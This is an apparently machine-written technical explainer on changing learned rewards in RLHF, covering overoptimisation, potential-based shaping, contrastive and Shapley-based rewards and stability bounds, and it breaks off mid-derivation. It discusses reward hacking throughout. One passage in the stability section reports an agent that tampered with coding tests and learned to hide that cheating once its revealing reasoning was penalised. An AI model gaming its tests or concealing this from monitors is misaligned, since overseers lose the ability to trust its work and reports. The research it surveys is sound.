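# Changing a Learned Reward Before Policy Optimisation in RLHF: Methods and Their Guarantees

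## What does a learned reward do in training, and where can it be changed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or tact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods that developers now apply after a model's initial training on text: fine-tuning on written demonstrations, fine-tuning on preferences (where RLHF dominates), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

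The true reward is the function that expresses what people actually prefer. Nobody observes it, so the scoring model supplies an estimate, the learned reward, which agrees with the true reward in most places and disagrees in some. Training pushes the language model toward whatever the learned reward rates highest, including its mistakes. One way to address this is a reward modification, a change made to the learned reward after fitting it and before training the language model on it. Whether the change helps depends on how comparisons are turned into scores and how those scores affect the language model's behaviour.

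### From comparisons to a reward model

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. For language models, the comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Choosing between two answers takes much less effort than writing an ideal one, so comparisons are easier to collect than demonstrations.

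The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, with reward r,

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is two points higher wins about 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the judge's choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

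Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the observed choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). This is logistic regression on reward differences, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than by its raw scores.

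### From the reward model to a policy

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over answers. The model is called the policy, written π, and its version at the start of reinforcement learning is called the reference policy, π_ref.

The simplest way to use a learned reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the model's weights. It is more common to train the policy on the reward, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A separate value network helps estimate how much better or worse than expected each token (a word or piece of a word) was. The update then raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest.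 PPO clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, so moving the policy far in a single round does little to improve the training objective.

Most RLHF objectives also charge the policy for leaving its starting point. In the work on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues added a penalty at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies agree. For one prompt the goal is then to maximise

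E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over answers that π gives, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

This problem has an exact solution. The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into minimising

Σ π(y)·[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Now define a candidate policy

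π_opt(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The constant Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = log π_opt(y) + log Z, and substituting this into the sum leaves KL(π‖π_opt) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, only the KL term matters. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π_opt itself:

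π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The argument assumes that the policy can be any distribution at all. A real network under PPO only approximates the optimum, and nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. Still, the formula shows what a reward does. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), read it as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. For any two answers,

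π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]·exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

Because the learned reward is exponentiated, each extra 2.3 points of reward at β = 1 multiplies an answer's odds by ten, even when those points come from an error in the reward.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D. D is terrible and the reference policy almost never gives it, but the reward model scores it highest. The last two columns show the formula's results with β = 1.

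| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | Probability after training on the learned reward | Probability after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.01 | −3 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.0002 |

The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.65. Training on the true reward would raise that to about 1.33. Training on the learned reward gives D about 60% of the probability and lowers the average true reward to about −1.26, even though the average learned reward rises from 0.74 to 4.12.

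Ordinary testing can miss an error like this. If annotators compare pairs of answers drawn from the reference policy, only about 2 pairs in 100 contain a D. Among pairs of two different answers, the learned reward ranks the better one higher 97% of the time, and its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy is still 0.5. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a baseline policy gives a poor answer 2% of the time and a spurious component of the reward ranks that answer highest. The reward correlates positively with quality until optimisation moves probability onto the poor answer.

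Actual reward models make this kind of mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### Overoptimisation

Lowering β in the example lets the policy chase the learned reward harder, and the two rewards come apart.

| β | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
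|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.12 | −1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5.97 | −2.96 |

Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs in this table where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It also happens in best-of-n sampling. With n = 7, the average true reward is about 1.44, because the selected answer is usually C. With n = 100, 63% of batches contain at least one D, which is always selected, and the average drops to about −1.17. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so raising D's score from 6 to 60 would not affect its results, but it would greatly change the KL-penalised policy.

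Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell under both PPO and best-of-n. The gain in gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve, fitted on n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed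 the decline, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy's moving into answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned pattern no longer holds. For example, a reward model may learn from its data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Answer D represents this case. Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward could not cause the decline, because selecting on the learned reward would still raise the true reward, even though part of the selection would be for noise. (Gao and colleagues derive this for a normally distributed true reward.) Their set-up leaves out another source of error, because a gold model cannot capture the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

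As a policy is optimised against a learned reward, the true reward often rises and then falls, but it can also rise throughout or fall from the start. The outcome depends on whether the learned reward's errors favour the answers that optimisation will find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong for every answer but does no harm because it ranks answers perfectly.

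More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and ask how much any policy could gain from M comparisons within a KL budget of K. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws beats the average by roughly √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. The KL budget limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows like √min(K, log M), and a KL budget much beyond log M only adds a risk of overoptimisation. By that law, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about a quarter.

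Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, support the slow growth. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold score followed √log M with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than that it is slow. The theoretical ceiling applies to any use of the comparisons, so no reward modification can exceed it within this theoretical model. A modification can stop a policy from losing gains that the data would have supported, but further gains require other information, such as an assumption about how answers resemble one another. The theoretical model excludes that assumption because it treats rewards as independent.

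Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the trained policy's own answers. In the example, this would expose D at once, since D now makes up 60% of the output. However, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model in rounds slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that methods of this type also overoptimise, along a curve of the same form that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. These methods also leave no separate reward to modify.

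### Where a modification acts, and what a proof about it can promise

In the standard pipeline, the reward model is fully trained before policy training begins. The methods modify its scores before the policy trains on them, and they fall into four families.

- Rescaling passes every score through a fixed function, for instance one that flattens high scores.
- Lowering uncertain rewards subtracts more from an answer's score the less the comparisons reveal about it, a strategy known as pessimism.
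- Retraining fits the reward model again under an objective that discourages high scores for unfamiliar answers.
- Correcting looks for particular errors in the scores and repairs them.

A modification can improve the trained policy substantially without making D's learned reward accurate. If it cuts that reward from 6 to 2, the same as C's, the reward is still five points too high, but at β = 1 the trained policy earns about 1.22, compared with 1.33 under a fully accurate reward. The trained policy is better than the reference whenever D's learned reward is below about 3.9.

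The theorems about these methods give three kinds of guarantee, which are easy to confuse because each can sound like a guarantee of safety. An invariance guarantee means that the policy that is best for the modified reward is also best for the learned reward. Adding 5 to all four scores has this property, as does potential-based shaping, which adds reward terms that cancel over a whole sequence of steps. Invariance relates the modified reward only to the learned reward, so the best policy still reflects the learned reward's errors, and D stays at 60%.

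A stability guarantee limits how much the policy can change when the reward changes slightly. This helps when two training runs produce slightly different reward models and a developer wants similar behaviour from both. The guarantee keeps the policy close to the one the true reward would produce only if the learned reward is already close to the true reward on every answer that matters. The learned reward for answer D has an error of 9 points, which at β = 1 multiplies D's odds by exp(9), or about 8,100.

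Of the three guarantees, only a regret guarantee is directly about the true reward. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than a stated comparison policy, so it depends on which comparison policy is chosen. The policy trained on the faulty reward has a regret of about 1.91 against the reference policy and about 2.59 against the policy trained on the true reward. A bound on regret needs assumptions that connect the data to the true reward. These are usually that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes and that the comparisons have enough coverage, meaning that they represent the answers the comparison policy would give. As Aouad and colleagues summarise a result that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023, a policy trained on the plain fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, given a coverage condition. Such a condition does not require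 much data on answers the comparison policy rarely gives. The policy trained on the true reward gives D about twice in 10,000 answers, so when it is the comparison policy, the comparisons need to be informative about A, B and C but can contain almost no information about D, provided the method does not give D a high score because data are missing.

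## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Developers often want to change a reward in a way that affects how quickly the policy learns but not what it should learn. A group of theorems describes which changes do this. The theorems guarantee that the best policy under the learned reward stays the same, but not that this policy is best under the true reward.

### Shifting, scaling and bending the scores

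Adding a term b that depends on the prompt but not on the answer leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Replacing r(y) with r(y) + b multiplies every weight π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) by exp(b/β), and it multiplies the constant Z by the same factor, so the two cancel. The best policy also stays the same for a network that cannot reach the exact optimum. Training does not affect which prompts appear, so the extra term adds the same constant to every policy's objective and their ranking does not change. RLHF depends on this because the preference comparisons used to learn the reward do not determine b.

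Now multiply the reward by a positive number c. The objective becomes

c·E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = c·(E_π[r(y)] − (β/c)·KL(π‖π_ref)).

Multiplying the reward r by a positive constant c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by c, because c·E[r] − β·KL = c(E[r] − (β/c)·KL) and the factor c outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best. For example, halving every score amounts to doubling β. Scaling leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no KL penalty. If c differs between prompts, the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference on some prompts than on others.

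A strictly increasing function, such as a sigmoid, keeps the order of the scores but can change the gaps between them. Without a KL penalty, the best policy stays the same, because it always gives the highest-scoring answer and the function doesn't change which answer that is. With a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the gaps, so it changes when they do. The table applies each kind of change to the four-answer example at β = 1.

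| Change to the learned reward | Scores of A, B, C, D | Best answer without a KL penalty | Probability of D with the penalty | Average true reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 6 | D | 0.60 | −1.26 |
| Add 5 to every score | 5, 6, 7, 11 | D | 0.60 | −1.26 |
| Halve every score | 0, 0.5, 1, 3 | D | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Keep a quarter of any excess above 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | D | 0.07 | 1.03 |

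The last two changes help here because they shrink D's lead, which would have done harm if D had really been the best answer.

The formula for the optimal policy also gives a converse. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

If two rewards have the same optimal policy at the same β, the first term on the right is the same for both, so the rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Adding a prompt-only term is therefore the only change to the scores of complete answers that preserves the KL-penalised optimum. To make the best policy give D less often, a modification must change the score differences between answers to the same prompt.

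### Potential-based shaping

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a developer can also choose when to give the reward. Researchers studied this choice long before RLHF, in a general setting where an agent in state s takes an action, moves to state s′ and receives a reward. A reward received k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at most 1.

When rewards are rare, extra rewards for apparent progress can speed up learning, but they can also distract the agent. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal learned to ride in a loop instead, collecting the extra reward over and over.

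Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

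Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γ^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. The agent would gain nothing by riding the bicycle in a loop, because returning to the starting point cancels any potential gained on the way.

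Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

Many learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that adding potential-based rewards to these algorithms leads to the same updates as starting their estimates at values taken from the potential. The agent therefore learns faster with a good potential than with a bad one, which gives it wrong initial estimates to correct.

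If an episode ends, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) remains. It depends on where and when the episode ends, and the policy influences both. The standard remedy, from *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017), is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

This condition is especially important for language models, because every complete answer is its own terminal state. If terminal potentials can take any value, Φ can be any function of the answer, and shaping becomes an ordinary change to the reward. For instance, giving D a terminal potential of −8 would lower its total from 6 to −2, which would help in this example but would not be covered by any invariance theorem.

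Potentials can also change during training. As Behboudian and colleagues recount, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the extra reward is γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s), where each potential is evaluated when the agent reaches that state, because the sum still telescopes.

A later method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns a potential from arbitrary advice and lets it depend on the action as well as the state. Behboudian and colleagues disproved the original claim that the optimal policy would not change if the potential started at zero. From any time t onwards, the extra rewards add up to minus the current potential of the action chosen at t, so once the learned potential differs between actions, the extra rewards favour some over others, even if the potential started at zero. Correcting for this restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning.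 Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed leaving the reward unchanged and biasing the policy toward the advice early in training, then reducing the bias to zero.

### Shaping tokens under a KL penalty

In RLHF, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rewards. Each token receives a KL penalty of −β·log(π(token)/π_ref(token)), the last token also receives the learned reward, and γ is typically 1.

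The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed reward function, whereas the KL penalty depends on the policy, but the telescoping argument still works. If γ = 1 and the potential is zero at the end of every answer, including answers that stop at a length limit, the shaping rewards for each answer add up to −Φ(x), where x is the prompt. Shaping does not affect the KL penalties, so it shifts every policy's objective by the same constant, which depends only on the prompt, and leaves the KL-penalised optimum unchanged.

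Suppose D has two tokens, and a developer who distrusts the first sets the potential to −10 after it. The policy loses 10 points for the first token and gains them back for the second. Early in training, this might discourage the policy from starting D. But D's total is still 6, and the best policy still produces D 60% of the time.

### Subtracting a baseline for each prompt

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the simplest of these invariances. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled up to five answers to each prompt from the reference policy and scored them with the reward model. During training, they subtracted the average of those scores from each new answer's score. The average depends only on the prompt and the stored samples, so subtracting it does not change the exact optimum. In the example,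 the average would be about 0.74, and D would still lead C by four points.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can still make training steadier. A basic policy-gradient method samples an answer y and updates the policy's parameters in proportion to the reward times ∇log π(y). The average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's answers is zero because the probabilities sum to one. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged, but it can make individual updates vary less.

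Suppose a policy has one adjustable parameter for each of the four answers. At the start of training, the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the parameters, is about 1.28 with the original scores and 0.59 after subtracting 0.74. If the reward model had scored every answer 10 points higher, the variance without a baseline would be about 77, and subtracting the new average would again reduce it to 0.59. PPO's value network already supplies a baseline, so an additional one helps to the extent that the value network's estimates are poor.

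Shen and colleagues also argue that contrastive rewards penalise uncertainty, but subtracting the same number from every answer to a prompt cannot penalise one uncertain answer relative to another. Their theorem concerns a reward that is either 0 or 1 and makes random errors, where c₀ is the chance of scoring a bad answer 1 and c₁ is the chance of scoring a good answer 0. The theorem contains a factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, which shrinks as the errors become more frequent. The errors alone produce this factor, because a good answer scores 1 − c₁ on average and a bad one scores c₀, so the gap between them is 1 − c₀ − c₁ with or without a baseline.

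The trained version also multiplied the contrastive reward by λ, the running average of the original reward divided by the running average of the contrastive one. This is equivalent to dividing β by λ, so it does change the KL-penalised optimum. λ also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If the policy's average learned reward has risen from 0.74 to 1.60, then λ is 1.60/0.86, or about 1.9. If every score were 10 points higher, λ would be about 13.5, and the KL penalty would be about seven times weaker.

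The main experiments with contrastive rewards, from early 2024, used Llama 7B, a small model by current standards. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and human annotators settled those it rated as ties or judged differently when the order of the answers was swapped. Contrastive rewards won more often than they lost against ordinary PPO on all four tasks, by 6 to 28 percentage points, though three of the tasks had only 100 test prompts each. An independent reward model scored the new method's summaries higher 74% of the time, but its answers on two dialogue datasets only 54% and 52% of the time.

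With Mistral 7B, the attack success rate on a safety test fell from 11.6% under PPO to 4.3%, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed (6.90 against 6.88). Gains were larger on prompts where the reference policy had done badly. Because the method changed both the baseline and the scale, we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from lower variance.

### Dividing one score among many tokens

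A reward given only at the last token does not show which parts of an answer earned it. SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, splits the learned reward among the answer's tokens, phrases or sentences using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The reward model scores versions of the answer with some segments blanked out. A segment's credit is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the segments could be put back.

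Suppose D consists of two phrases, and the reward model gives 1 to the first phrase alone, 3 to the second alone and 6 to both. The first phrase adds 1 to the reward if it is included before the second and 3 if it is included after, so its credit is the average, 2. The second phrase adds 3 or 5, so its credit is 4. The credits sum to 6, the reward for the whole answer. A phrase can also have negative credit, such as "disturbing to sit through" in a film review that should be positive. An earlier method, which divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, cannot assign negative credit and tends to give most of the reward to the last few tokens.

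Cao and colleagues present SCAR as potential-based shaping, but their proof relies on the simpler fact that the credits for a complete answer sum to its learned reward. At γ = 1, this leaves every answer's total reward unchanged, and therefore every policy's objective. The credits do not fit the definition of a potential on partial answers, because a phrase's credit depends on what comes after it. The proof still holds at γ = 1, the value used in all their experiments. With γ below 1, an answer would score higher if its good phrases came early, and the proof would fail.

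The proof also assumes that a blank answer scores zero, but a real reward model may give it a different score. If the software leaves that score out of the credits, each total shifts by that amount. The shift does not change the best policy when the blank answer is the same for every answer to a prompt. However, SCAR replaces missing segments with spaces, so the blank answer may vary with the original answer's length, and the shift could slightly favour some lengths over others.

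Averaged over five runs, SCAR's policies reached higher learned rewards than ordinary RLHF with the same PPO settings. They scored 9.27 versus 6.86 on film reviews, 4.35 versus 1.60 on summaries and 7.31 versus 6.93 on instruction following. Both methods have the same optimum, so these gaps suggest that ordinary training stopped well short of it. Language-model judges preferred SCAR's summaries 61% of the time and its answers to instructions 56% of the time, which is some evidence that quality also improved. Scoring so many partial answers takes a lot of computation. A thousand training steps on summaries took 48 GPU-hours with credit for each token and 7 with credit for each phrase.

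### Learned potentials

The shaping term can itself come from a trained model. MeRLa, by Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks before reinforcement learning begins. The network reads a summary of the prompt and of the complete answer and outputs one number, which MeRLa multiplies by 0.3 and adds to the learned reward. To support a claim of invariance, Chu trains the network to stay close to the form

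Σ_t [γφ(prompt and first t tokens) − φ(prompt and first t−1 tokens)].

This form does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. At γ = 1 its terms sum to φ(prompt and complete answer) − φ(prompt), and the theorem does not require φ to be zero for complete answers. According to the proof, the sum does not depend on the policy because it depends only on the first and last states, but the last state depends on the policy. Any function of the complete answer can be written in this form by setting φ to that function at the end and to zero everywhere else. The small deviation that Chu reports, 0.0034, therefore does not show that the best policy stayed the same.

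Requiring φ to be zero for complete answers would restore invariance at γ = 1, but the network would then give the same number to every answer to a prompt. It could no longer do what it is mainly trained to do, which is to score preferred answers above rejected ones. MeRLa is better understood as adding a second learned reward to the first.

With Llama 3 8B trained with GRPO, MeRLa reportedly raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%, averaged over three runs. These gains may mean that the second reward contained useful information, but they are not evidence for shaping that preserves the optimum. Chu also argues that invariance guarantees that the shaping cannot reduce expected performance. Even exact invariance would not guarantee this, because it concerns only the best policy, and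 a finite training run may produce a different one.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, acknowledge that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. In their design for agents in simulated environments, a language model divides a task into subgoals and rates progress toward the current one from 0 to 1. The potential is this rating multiplied by a constant. Hounwanou et al. state that the set of optimal policies stays the same however wrong the ratings are.

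Their algorithm does not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, because it uses the old subgoal in both terms of F even on a step where the subgoal changes. Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 1 as the agent completes a subgoal, and the next subgoal starts at 0. F never subtracts the drop back to 0, so the agent keeps a bonus for each completed subgoal. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would fix this.

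The numerical check by Hounwanou and colleagues also does not constrain the potential at the terminal state. It uses a three-state problem with γ = 0.9, in which the best policy reaches the goal in two steps and earns 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the leftover term γ²·Φ(s₂) and s₂ is the goal. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but a different potential could have changed it. With a potential of −2 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, reaching the goal would be worth −0.72, less than the value of about −0.47 for moving back and forth between the first two states forever. They switched shaping off in their small training experiment to save computation, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the method affects learning.

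In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) set the terminal potential to zero and tested shaping in training. Their simulated robot arms earned a reward only when an object was in its goal position. A small vision-language model compared pairs of images and labelled which image showed more progress, and a network trained on those labels supplied the potential.

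In a button-pressing task, only 59% of the labels were correct, yet the robot learned faster than with a reward experts had designed by hand. In a door-opening task, the researchers replaced the model with a source of labels whose accuracy they controlled. Even when every label was wrong, the robot learned to open the door, though slowly at first. An earlier method that added the network's output directly to the reward sometimes settled on suboptimal policies.

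The robots' original reward measured success, so invariance kept errors in the potential from changing the goal. In RLHF, invariance also preserves the learned reward's errors, so a method that speeds up training may only bring the policy to D sooner.

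## How much can a small error in the reward change the policy?

Invariance theorems cover changes a developer makes on purpose, while stability guarantees cover accidental ones, such as the small differences between one fitted reward model and the next. Papers use "stability" to mean three different things.

- **Stability of the optimum** means that the best policy changes little when the reward changes little. It compares two rewards and ignores how anyone trains the policy.
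- **Algorithmic stability** means that training gives nearly the same result after a developer replaces one item in the dataset. Learning theorists use it to show that performance on the training data carries over to new data.
- **Training stability** means that a single run goes smoothly, without sudden spikes or collapses. Subtracting a baseline can help with this, as can bounding the reward, which limits the variance of the returns.

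A method can have all three and still produce a bad policy, such as one that gives D 60% of the time.

### Why the best policy can jump

Suppose a reward model scores a truthful answer 2.00 and a flattering answer 1.99. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the truthful answer. If refitting the reward model raises the flattering answer's score to 2.01, the best policy always gives the flattering one. This 0.02 change in one score reverses the policy's behaviour but raises the highest achievable learned reward by only 0.01. The policy's true reward may change much more, because people may strongly prefer one answer even when the reward model scores the two almost equally.

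*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves general versions of these facts for an agent that takes a sequence of actions with a discount factor γ below 1. If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of each action under optimal play changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is a standard result. The best policy also changes continuously with the reward if every state has exactly one best action under the original reward and all nearby rewards.

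When m actions tie for best and the policy chooses among them uniformly at random, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best action. The policy then moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability to that action, which is half for two tied actions and 90% for ten. Xu proves this by adding a small amount to the value of one tied action, then working backwards to find a reward function that produces the new values. That reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ) times the amount added.

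Exact ties are common when a program gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, since many different texts get the same reward. A reward model that outputs real numbers rarely produces exact ties, but near-ties have a similar effect. If the best complete answer leads by more than 2ε, changing each score by up to ε cannot put another answer ahead of it, but with a smaller lead it may.

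D is the worst answer, but the learned reward scores it four points above C, so it remains the highest-scoring answer after any change of less than two points to each score.

### What entropy regularisation restores

A policy's entropy, the average of −log π over its own choices, is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. Xu adds α times the entropy to the objective and shows that the jumps disappear. If two rewards differ by at most ε, then in every state the best policies differ by at most

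ε/(2α(1 − γ))

in total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that one must move to turn one policy into the other. In exchange, the policy gives up some learned reward, because it sometimes chooses actions that it values less.

RLHF usually sets γ to 1, which makes this bound infinite. Treating a complete answer as a single action avoids this, because there are no later rewards to discount. An entropy bonus is then equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy makes all answers equally likely. The table shows the two-answer example with this reference policy.

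| β | Probability of the flattering answer when it scores 1.99 | Probability when it scores 2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.4975 | 0.5025 |

Any positive β makes the change continuous, but a very small β still allows a change that a user would experience as a jump.

### Does the theory explain observed failures?

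Xu also uses the theorems to interpret other groups' experiments, but this argument is weaker. In one experiment, Baker and colleagues trained an agent on coding tasks where it could cheat by tampering with the tests. When they penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the agent cheated less often but learned to hide its remaining cheating. Xu interprets this as a jump between two strategies with nearly equal rewards. However, as Xu acknowledges, nobody knows how much the penalty changed the reward, and a large change in reward can greatly alter a policy without any discontinuity.

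Fu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from about 14% to 28%, but the share of prompts on which it followed every formatting or length instruction fell from about 16% to 10%. The reward did not depend on whether the model followed these instructions, which is enough to explain the decline.

Xu's own experiment comes closer to a test. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large shifts in scores on several safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Xu does not say how much the reward changed, and compares only one trained model per condition. Xu notes elsewhere that noise alone can make two runs differ, so measuring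 how much of the shift came from the reward would require repeated runs.

Developers can also use near-ties by adding a small reward that favours the responses they want. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token its output was above or below a target length. The model learned to match requested lengths and was no less accurate than the baseline.

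### The bound under a KL penalty

For the KL-penalised objective, the closed-form optimum gives a simple bound. Take two rewards r₁ and r₂ that differ by at most ε on every answer to a prompt. Their optimal policies are π₁ and π₂, with constants Z₁ and Z₂. Taking logarithms of the formula π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z for each and subtracting gives

log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = (r₁(y) − r₂(y))/β − (log Z₁ − log Z₂).

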